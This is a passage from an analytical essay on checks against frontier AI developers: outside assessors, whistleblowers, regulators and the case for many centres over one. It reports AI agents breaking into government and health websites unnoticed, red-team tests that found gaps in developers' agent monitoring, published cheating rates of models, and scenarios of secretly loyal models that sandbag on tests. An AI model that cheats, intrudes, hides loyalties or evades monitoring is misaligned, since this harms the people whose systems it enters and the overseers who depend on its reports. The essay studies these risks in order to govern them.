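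METR's report had no automatic consequence. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Under the policy, the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. METR's findings may have prompted the statement, or Anthropic may have planned to make it anyway. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so people with no connection to METR now had a way to punish the company if the claim was misleading.

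An earlier disagreement shows that an assessor can influence a developer by criticism alone. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other faults, the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, and METR published its reviews of both the original and the planned revision so that readers could see the difference.

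### How independent the assessors are

METR does not depend on fees from the companies it assesses, so it avoids the commercial pressure that verifiers face when developers hire them. METR says that donations fund it, and it took no payment for the work at Anthropic. It says donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, for three reasons. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company might have to withdraw from auditing it. Many of the people who understand frontier models know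 one another, so a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a developer would leave few qualified assessors. But METR could still keep employees from assessing companies where they have close ties, as Valencia's water court excludes a syndic from cases involving the syndic's own canal.

Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, which METR relied on mostly for data analysis. The assessors therefore shared a technology with the company as well as a source of information. This would matter only if a developer's model were both able and inclined to distort such an analysis, and METR can repeat important calculations with other tools. It would be sensible to do so routinely.

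Gyges's point about authority is probably the strongest of the three. A bank supervisor works for a public body and can't be dismissed by the bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement. A company that ended such an arrangement after a bad report would look guilty, which gives METR some protection, but only if the company cares how it looks.

### What a company's own monitoring misses

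All these arrangements supplement developers' own monitoring, which has serious gaps. During 2026, OpenAI's agents entered US government websites without the company noticing. An assessor who relied on OpenAI's records of suspicious behaviour would also have missed this, because the company's own system supplies those records.

METR has tested such systems directly. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found several new weaknesses. These tests do not show how often real misbehaviour gets past the monitors, but they do show that one or two people could find weaknesses at two large developers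 in less than a month.

The owners of the sites that agents visit could also provide information. A government office or a company such as Hugging Face keeps its own records of who enters its systems, and the developer cannot edit them. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about working as an evaluator. If the operators of many large sites reported suspicious visits to assessors, the assessors could check these reports against the developer's records, and a visit that appeared in only one of them would reveal a gap in the monitoring. The reports would not cover a model that never left the developer's own computers.

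### Employees who speak up

Employees can see things that an assessor would have to know to ask about, such as an unusual order from an executive. Whether employees report what they see depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must leave that person out of the briefing, which is one of the few rules in the field plainly written with untrustworthy leaders in mind.

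The protection has three limits. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may fall outside it. It protects reports to officials or to people inside the company who can act on them, but not to the press. And its definition of catastrophic risk includes dangers such as help with building weapons, AI systems that commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and AI systems that escape control, but does not clearly cover a chief executive who uses an obedient model to gain illegitimate power. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts to officials, but the early steps of a power grab might all be legal.

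A dispute at OpenAI suggests how much employees may feel they risk by raising concerns. By early October 2026, the company had dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). They had been involved in the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three published a letter in response, and OpenAI defended its decision in a memo to staff and a public statement. The researchers expect the dismissals to make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

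OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss them. Companies have to protect secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But colleagues who don't know the details will see that three people who investigated an embarrassing incident lost their jobs, and may suspect that the investigation was the reason, even if OpenAI is right. It would help if an outsider reviewed any dismissal of safety staff and published a finding, because a fair dismissal would then frighten people less.

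Employees still talk to reporters. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). In internal tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some employees thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

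The article revealed to the public something that outside tests could not have, and both companies responded to it. But anonymous accounts do not show how widespread a view is, and readers can't examine the tests behind it. An assessor with access to both companies could examine those tests, which is a good reason to have both staff and assessors monitor developers.

### Public scores

Outside groups can test a released model and publish the results without permission. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose measures include how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

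| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan puts every model through the same scenarios, so customers can compare them, and a developer whose model does badly has a commercial reason to improve it. No developer can dismiss Gray Swan for publishing a bad score, though a developer could make its models harder to test by closing Gray Swan's account.

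We can learn little from the scores about the people in charge. The same Google executives were responsible for both the third model in the table and the last. OpenAI has the best score, but that doesn't show who inside OpenAI may use its unreleased models or what they use them for. Developers can also train a model to do well in published scenarios without making it more honest elsewhere, so the scores will be more useful if Gray Swan keeps some scenarios secret and changes them often.

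Campaigners look more closely at companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* on their governance and openness as well as their models. The institute has to rely mainly on published documents and what the companies choose to tell it, so a company with excellent policies that its leaders ignore could still get a good grade.

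### Watching the canal and the farmers

Under Elinor Ostrom's fourth principle, monitors should watch both the resource and the people using it. Most of the monitors described here watch only the models, which is like Valencia's ditch-riders measuring the water without checking who opens the gates.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. But if OpenAI's leaders tried to seize power, a model that faithfully helped them could pass every one of Apollo's tests, because it would be doing what they intended. Better alignment could even make a power grab easier, since a model that reliably obeys the people at the top is more useful to them.

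METR comes closer to examining conduct. When it compares a public risk report with the private version, it is checking whether a company's leaders have been candid. Amodei's pledge would go further, because it asks assessors to verify that the company keeps its commitments. To look for an insider power grab, they would also need to see:

1. who can use the strongest models, and who can do so with safeguards or monitoring switched off
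2. what senior people have asked those models to do, in records they cannot edit
3. who can change a model's instructions or training, and whether a second person has to approve it
4. large uses of computing power that don't match any known project

Executives would have legitimate objections to some of this, because their work with a model might include legal advice, personnel matters or plans for an acquisition. But assessors would not have to read everything. They could check that the records are complete, read a random sample, and look more closely only when something seems wrong. Most of what they read would not need to appear in a public report.

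Under the principle, monitors should also be accountable to the users as a group. In Valencia, one farmer who is caught stealing cannot dismiss the syndic whom all the farmers elected. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have separate agreements with assessors, which each company can probably end or decline to renew. A joint contract would be safer if several developers hired the same assessors for a fixed term and only a majority could dismiss them, because a company that disliked a report would need its rivals' support to do so. The developers might all prefer weak assessors, so the public would also need some say, perhaps through seats for outsiders on the body that hires them.

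Judged by the fifth principle, the arrangements have several mild penalties but no heavy ones. An assessor can raise a problem privately, criticise a report in public, disclose that the company has removed evidence or refused to confirm a finding, and finally resign and say why. These steps suit an honest company that makes a mistake, and Anthropic's response to criticism of its February report suggests that they have some effect. But none of the monitors can fine a developer, stop a training run or remove an executive, so a leader willing to accept bad publicity can ignore them. To impose a heavier penalty, assessors have to persuade someone else to act, such as an insurer, a court or a regulator.

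Employees are the exception, because a frontier developer cannot easily replace them if they leave together. Their one use of this power, at OpenAI in November 2023, is not reassuring. The board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone.

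## States, federations and international bodies as overlapping regulators of AI

Unlike rivals, assessors and campaigners, governments can fine a frontier developer, order it to withdraw a model, cut off its supply of chips or prosecute its executives. At the end of 2026, no government holds all of these powers over every developer, and no higher authority governs those that hold some of them. Formally, this is a polycentric system, but whether it restrains anyone depends on what each authority can do without another's permission and on who can take its powers away.

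### What each authority can do alone

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those above the revenue threshold must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which few other laws cover. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation but cannot stop a release.

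*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws as much as to regulate companies now.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

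The European Union's powers are much stronger than California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

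The US federal government has no general law on frontier AI safety. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. The government's compulsory powers come from older laws, under which the Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips and prosecutors can bring charges for hacking or fraud.

China's 2023 rules require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China can have a service suspended, and can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Since the leading American developers do not officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, these powers mostly affect Chinese companies.

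| Authority | Strongest power it can use alone | Who can take the power away |
|---|---|---|
| California | Suing for up to $1 million per violation | Congress, or a court that finds the law invalid |
| New York, from 2027 | Suing for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Congress, or a court that finds the law invalid |
| European Commission | Removing a model from the European market; fines of up to 3% of turnover | The EU's own lawmakers |
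| US federal executive | Refusing chip exports; prosecution | Congress |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Keeping a service from the Chinese public | The Communist Party leadership |

American states hold their powers by right, since the president can't appoint their legislators or dismiss their attorneys general. But the US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override a state's AI law, though the president can't do so alone. The US government can't repeal the European Union's AI Act, but it can threaten the EU with tariffs.

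CAISI, by contrast, has little independence, because the executive can reorganise or close it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, proposes that Congress end this by making it a permanent institution with clear legal powers and its own funding. China's regulators are more powerful but no more independent, because the same party leadership controls all of them. Like the Soviet Union's many councils, they count as one centre within the country, although China as a whole is independent of the United States.

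States also have power over developers through company law, which gets less attention. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In return, they obtained commitments, including that a safety committee of the non-profit parent would keep the power to halt a release. State powers under company law concern how a company is run, so they affect its leaders more directly than rules about testing do. An act of Congress that overrode only state AI laws might leave these powers in place.

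### Few cases so far

Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a developer under its new law by early December 2026. The EU had been able to do so for only four months.

Enforcing California's SB 53 would involve interpreting companies' own published plans, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without precautions that its plan required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and the two sides disagreed about what the plan's wording meant. Because the law holds companies to their own plans, they have a reason to write vague ones.

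Private citizens have sued under an older law, California's computer crime statute. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action in San Francisco over the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. If they win, a court will have punished conduct that no AI regulator had acted on. Vincent Ostrom wanted citizens to have this kind of second route.

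Incident reporting has gone badly where no law required it. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September. Days later, the company omitted the case from the list of incidents it published with its new reporting protocol.

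SB 53 might not have helped even if the portal had been in California. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that breaks into a health portal without hurting anyone may fit neither description. The Carnegie report lists better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still needs to make.

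Italy's data protection authority, which had no special AI law to enforce, has come closest to using a veto. In March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. The authority obtained these changes without waiting for the rest of Europe, but it could only keep the product out of Italy, and OpenAI went on developing its models throughout.

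### How rules cross borders

A government can influence how a company behaves in other countries by controlling access to domestic customers. Suppose a developer makes $4 billion a year in Europe. Following a European rule worldwide would cost it $700 million a year. Following the rule only in Europe would cost $900 million, made up of $300 million to comply and $600 million to keep a separate European version. Leaving Europe would cost $4 billion, so the developer's cheapest choice is to follow the rule everywhere.

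If the separate version cost only $20 million, the developer would comply in Europe alone. Companies can also comply locally with rules about what a chatbot may say, by adding a filter for one country. Rules about testing a model before release are more likely to spread, since the same model usually serves everyone. Developers can also delay a European release or skip it, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

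A government that regulates AI by controlling access to its market has little power over a model that nobody sells. The EU's AI Act mainly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, and China's rules apply to services offered to the public. An executive planning an insider power grab could use the company's strongest unreleased model and would not need European or Chinese customers.

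A disclosure requirement can more easily have effects outside its jurisdiction than a prohibition can. Once a developer publishes its safety plan to comply with California law, a regulator in Brussels, a journalist in Nairobi or an investor's lawyer can compare the plan with what the company does and try to hold the company to it, even if they had no power to demand a plan themselves. But the summaries about internal models go only to the state, so outsiders can't use them to check the models that matter most for a power grab.

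Governments that control chips or data centres can constrain an AI developer even if it sells nothing. The United States licenses exports of the best chips, Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them is in the Netherlands. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which the chip industry also needs. A government can also send police into a data centre on its territory or cut off the power. Several states could therefore physically obstruct a developer, but an American company whose chips and data centres are already in the United States is exposed mainly to the American authorities.

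### The fight over federal override

The main current dispute about polycentric governance of AI is whether the US federal government should override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a state may hesitate to enforce a law it expects to spend years defending.

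Supporters of one national rule start from the scale of the problem, much as supporters of a single metropolitan government did. A dangerous model trained in California threatens people in every state, most of whom can't vote there. Fifty different laws could impose contradictory duties, and small companies would find it hardest to keep up. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that a state office lacks.

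OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". It argues that the states have worked out a common approach, which Congress should adopt nationally and then override state laws covering the same frontier risks. States would stay free to experiment in areas such as child protection and electricity. The national law would build on existing state requirements, such as published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and would add a formal role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

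Under the plan, CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend precautions but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI's reason for the deadline is that a slow agency should not hold up useful products. But someone could then weaken the check just by leaving CAISI short of staff. OpenAI also says it wants many evaluators instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". Its plan provides for them, but one legislature could change the rules they would all work under.

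Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company then described that wording as "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

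The bill's requirement to go to court is a useful check, because an official who could ban any model at will could also favour an ally or punish a critic. But the standard of proof is a problem. By the time a government can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, the model may already have done the damage, and the developer will hold most of the evidence.

Part of the case for keeping state powers is that the states have acted and Congress has not. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals of its own AI task force "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. If Congress had overridden the states in 2025, California would not have had the law that OpenAI proposed copying. Future risks will presumably require new laws, and the states will be unable to try them out if Congress has barred states from regulating AI.

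State powers also protect against a federal government that doesn't want to act. A federal override would be a common-cause failure of the kind discussed earlier, because one vote would disable every state's safeguard at once. The risk is greatest if the federal executive is allied with a developer, since nobody else in the country could enforce the rules against them once the states' powers were overridden.

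Much of the conflict would disappear if Congress separated writing the rules from enforcing them. It could set a single national standard and let state attorneys general sue under it, as it did for children's online privacy. Developers would have one set of duties, and a president who told federal lawyers to ignore a violation could not stop California from suing. Congress could also set a minimum and allow states to exceed it, though companies would then face the differing rules they complain about. Under either arrangement, Congress could later repeal the standard, and only states' own laws would protect against that.

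### The Joint Commitment

While Congress argued, the White House obtained a promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The summary in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the text at length, sets out four layers of "controls and audits" for each company:

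1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

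The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote one engineering professor who thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation, and another who doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing.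 They add that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump compared the document to a constitution. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as largely settled.

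The agreement is a poor constitution by Vincent Ostrom's standards. Ostrom wanted limits that the people bound by them could not remove on their own, but each company can abandon this agreement. The layers of oversight also form a chain that ends with the company's own board. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for a company that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be.

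A board committee's power depends on who chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so a committee that opposed him would survive only if he were willing to keep it. The dangers listed in the text do not include an executive misusing a model that works perfectly.

The promise may still help people who did not sign it. American regulators have long treated a company's broken promise to the public as deception, and a state attorney general could try that argument if a signatory never hired an auditor. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with wrongdoing. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually brings federal deception cases. A state could bring such a case without his permission, unless Congress had overridden that power too.

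Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A few days later, he announced the force described in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton is the director of national intelligence, and the force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump can dismiss Clayton and Bessent. The force may bring more expertise to bear on the companies, but it adds no centre independent of the president.

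OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July. Görgen says they hope to launch it by early 2027 and that it would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. The irrigators Elinor Ostrom studied also wrote their own rules, but they were the ones who would suffer from a breach. Most of the people who would suffer if an AI company broke the rules would have no part in writing them. Görgen, who writes about the governments of the Global South, thinks those governments have been left to watch.

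### A new institution or a network

In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for compulsory testing of AI before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. The leaders, headed by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

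Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the call for testing but is wary of the proposed institution. His alternative draws on the history of the internet, which no single body runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out the numbers that identify networks, and ICANN coordinates names such as ".org". Each does a narrow job and depends on the others.

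In 1988 the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was disorganised. A coordination centre was set up afterwards, but it never gained authority over internet security worldwide. Countries, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of them founded a forum, FIRST, to share what they learned. Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to grow in the same way. Each would be able to test models and investigate incidents, using methods similar enough that test results from London and Nairobi could be compared. A researcher in Nairobi may also notice a problem in how a model handles a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

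Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, but a difference in incentives probably weakens the comparison more. A network that ignores the internet's technical standards can't exchange data with the rest, while a developer that ignores a safety standard loses nothing automatically and may get ahead. FIRST helps people who already want to fix a problem, whereas a check on a developer's leaders has to work when those leaders don't want to fix it. The internet also had a central authority in the background for longer than the comparison implies, because until 2016 the US Commerce Department had to approve changes to the master list of top-level domains.

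The choice is less stark than Komaitis's title implies, because an institution that verifies compliance and calls meetings is not an apex authority unless it can also overrule its members. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The agency is therefore a weak enforcer, but its inspectors give states shared evidence that they would otherwise lack. A similar body for AI would fit into a network whose members could decide separately how to respond to its findings.

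The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far made only a limited agreement. According to Rugaber and colleagues, they arranged a channel for handling AI incidents when President Xi visited Washington in September. Trump said a few days later that he did not want to cooperate too much, because the United States was ahead. Britain has secured further pledges from AI companies. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among those that accepted ten principles for responsible development in December, after talks that began with a meeting hosted by King Charles.

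### Many regulators, one source

Komaitis's most important warning is that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence needed to regulate them. That dependence would weaken every arrangement described above. California, New York and the EU have separate legal powers, but if all three rely on the same developer's reports, they share a source of information.

Görgen recounts that researchers at Transluce, which is outside both OpenAI and the government, found visits by OpenAI's agents to the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had missed these visits.

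Expertise is also so scarce that the same people move between regulators and the companies they regulate. According to the notes to the Carnegie report, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a state office badly needs such people. But a government may be slow to contradict a developer if its experts hope to work there next.

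Komaitis proposes that governments build their own capacity to test models and accredit institutes that can be trusted with access to them. Getting access is the hard part, because most governments can only ask for it. The European Commission can demand access to models on the European market and fine developers that refuse. If it used that power and shared what it learned with California or Australia, they would have evidence that wasn't written by developers. For a model that has not been released outside the company, even the Commission would mostly have to rely on what the developer reports.

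## Whether many centres can hold back a developer that pulls ahead

An unreleased model might put one frontier developer so far ahead that rivals, assessors and governments would be too weak to restrain the developer's leaders. One response is to bring the most advanced AI under a single authority before this happens, but anyone who captured that authority would face no rivals.

### The case for several developers

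The fullest account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies very advanced AI. It describes three ways in which a small group could use such AI to take over a country, even an established democracy:

1. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Until now even dictators have needed other people's help, and people can refuse.
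2. A developer's leaders could build AI with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve an army or a ministry but really takes orders from them.
3. A few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better than any human expert at hacking, political strategy or designing weapons.

All three could happen with several developers, but Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with only one. Developers of similar ability can test one another's AI for secret loyalties. With a single project, outsiders would know far less than the project about how to hide a loyalty or find one. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalty. Without competitors, it would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. The army and the government would depend on one supplier, so any flaw in its AI would be in all their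 systems.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed spreading the most advanced research among independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but would not control the laboratories. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another, keep many of them from the public, and accept a ban on using AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio was mainly worried about "rogue AIs", his term for dangerous systems whether or not a person intends the harm. If democracy collapsed in one of the countries, or one laboratory produced a rogue AI, the other laboratories would have AI of about the same strength with which to resist.

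Under the proposal, laboratories share their discoveries, which keeps any one of them from pulling ahead. But laboratories that build on the same discoveries may also copy the same hidden flaw. Bengio also wants an umbrella organisation to set safety standards and perhaps to pool the laboratories' computers. If it could cut off any laboratory's access to computers, it would be close to an apex authority, so each laboratory would need enough computers of its own to keep working after a dispute.

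### The case for one authority

A single authority could order a developer to stop without first finding allies, so it would avoid the hesitation that a court and a legislature face in the resistance game.

This argument has less historical support than one might expect. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares international bodies in other fields and lists slowness as a disadvantage of centralisation. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the round of trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. These delays came from setting up institutions and agreeing on rules, so an authority that already existed might still act quickly. But no such authority exists for AI, and one would have to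 be ready before a developer pulled ahead.

One authority would also leave violators with no other body to turn to. When several bodies cover the same subject, a government or company can take its business to the one that suits it, which is called forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a second organisation and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. Weak parties sometimes do the same, as when campaigners against landmines got their treaty by leaving a forum where talks had stalled. But the United States has led most successful examples, so a powerful AI developer would probably gain more from forum shopping than its critics would.

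Whether a developer can escape control by choosing among many centres depends on how their powers combine. Suppose five regulators each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, independently of the others. A developer that needs only one approval has a 67 per cent chance of getting it, while one that needs all five has a chance of about 0.03 per cent. Forum shopping is therefore a much bigger problem when any one centre can give permission than when each centre can refuse it, although five vetoes will also stop many harmless projects.

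The remaining argument is that rival developers may neglect safety for fear of finishing second, and that racing may also leave too little time to build safeguards against a power grab. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of merging Western countries' work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Western companies would stop racing one another, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. The merger would also remove some benefits of competition, such as companies' desire to expose faults in a rival's system or to look more responsible by publishing safety research.

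The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Merging the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead and let it slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, and American politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to pause it. A single project would also have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government in securing them, but spies would try harder and sooner to steal from it.

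Forethought's best guess in the note is that centralising would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. Forethought calls this very uncertain, and warns against being very confident that centralising would be good.

### How each side answers the other

Supporters of a single project can reply that courts, legislators and allied countries could oversee it, and that the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, so that the public had good AI too. Forethought accepts that these measures would help but doubts they would last. A company in a competitive market sells its models because it needs the money, whereas a single project would sell them because of a policy, which its leaders might cancel once they were strong enough.

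Competition among many centres can produce a single winner, which is a problem for people who support having many. The cost of training frontier models keeps rising, so fewer companies can compete. If AI starts to do most AI research, the first developer to reach that point may improve much faster than the rest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme version, in which the first project to build AGI in effect becomes the world's government. Rejecting a planned single project could therefore still lead to one project dominating, without the courts or allied governments that a plan could have included.

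Powerful interests can also capture either a central institution or a scattered system. A single institution is easier to lobby because there is only one target. But Cihon and colleagues point out that in a scattered system, a powerful actor can afford to send people to every meeting and smaller parties cannot. They warn mainly against creating a badly designed central body and then being unable to replace it.

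Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a compromise in which several governments would develop AGI together. They could appoint directors, inspect the work and withhold money, so no single government would own the project. But whoever runs the computers day to day might still be the main threat, and a government that could only complain could not restrain that person. Each partner would therefore need some power it could use alone, such as control of one of the data centres.

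The case for many centres seems stronger than the case for a single authority when the danger is a power grab by insiders. The best arguments for a single authority are that it would reduce racing and improve security, but these mostly concern accidents and theft. Its main weakness is that insiders could use it to seize power. The case for many centres assumes that they can still stop a developer that pulls ahead, which depends on whether the conditions that made mutual checks work elsewhere also hold here.

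### Five conditions from the canals

The irrigators and villagers Elinor Ostrom studied had several advantages they did not have to create. The rival branches of government that Vincent Ostrom wrote about had some of the same advantages.

Farmers in Valencia had roughly comparable power, so none of them could defeat all the others. Power in AI is more concentrated. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* notes that only a handful of firms and states have access to the largest clusters of chips. Forethought observed in April 2025 that only three companies had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. A leader could also use its advantage to pull further ahead by buying up chips, lobbying for rules that hurt its competitors or sabotaging their work.

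Governments still have armies, police and control of the electricity supply, so a developer with the best AI is not yet the strongest party by ordinary measures. But comparing each side's total strength can mislead. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters often do this by making their victory look inevitable. An army whose officers all took advice from one AI system would be especially vulnerable, since whoever controlled the system could tell every officer at once that the others had already given in. In the resistance game, this would make each officer think others were less likely to resist.

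Mutual monitoring depends on conduct that others can see, such as a farmer's open gate. Nobody outside a data centre can see what a model is doing. When *AI-Enabled Coups* came out, no rule made developers disclose what their internal models could do. California now requires summaries from the largest developers, but they write these themselves. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests, and as AI takes over research, fewer employees will notice anything odd. Outsiders can still observe new buildings, chip purchases and electricity use, which give a rough idea of how much computing a developer does but not what it is for.

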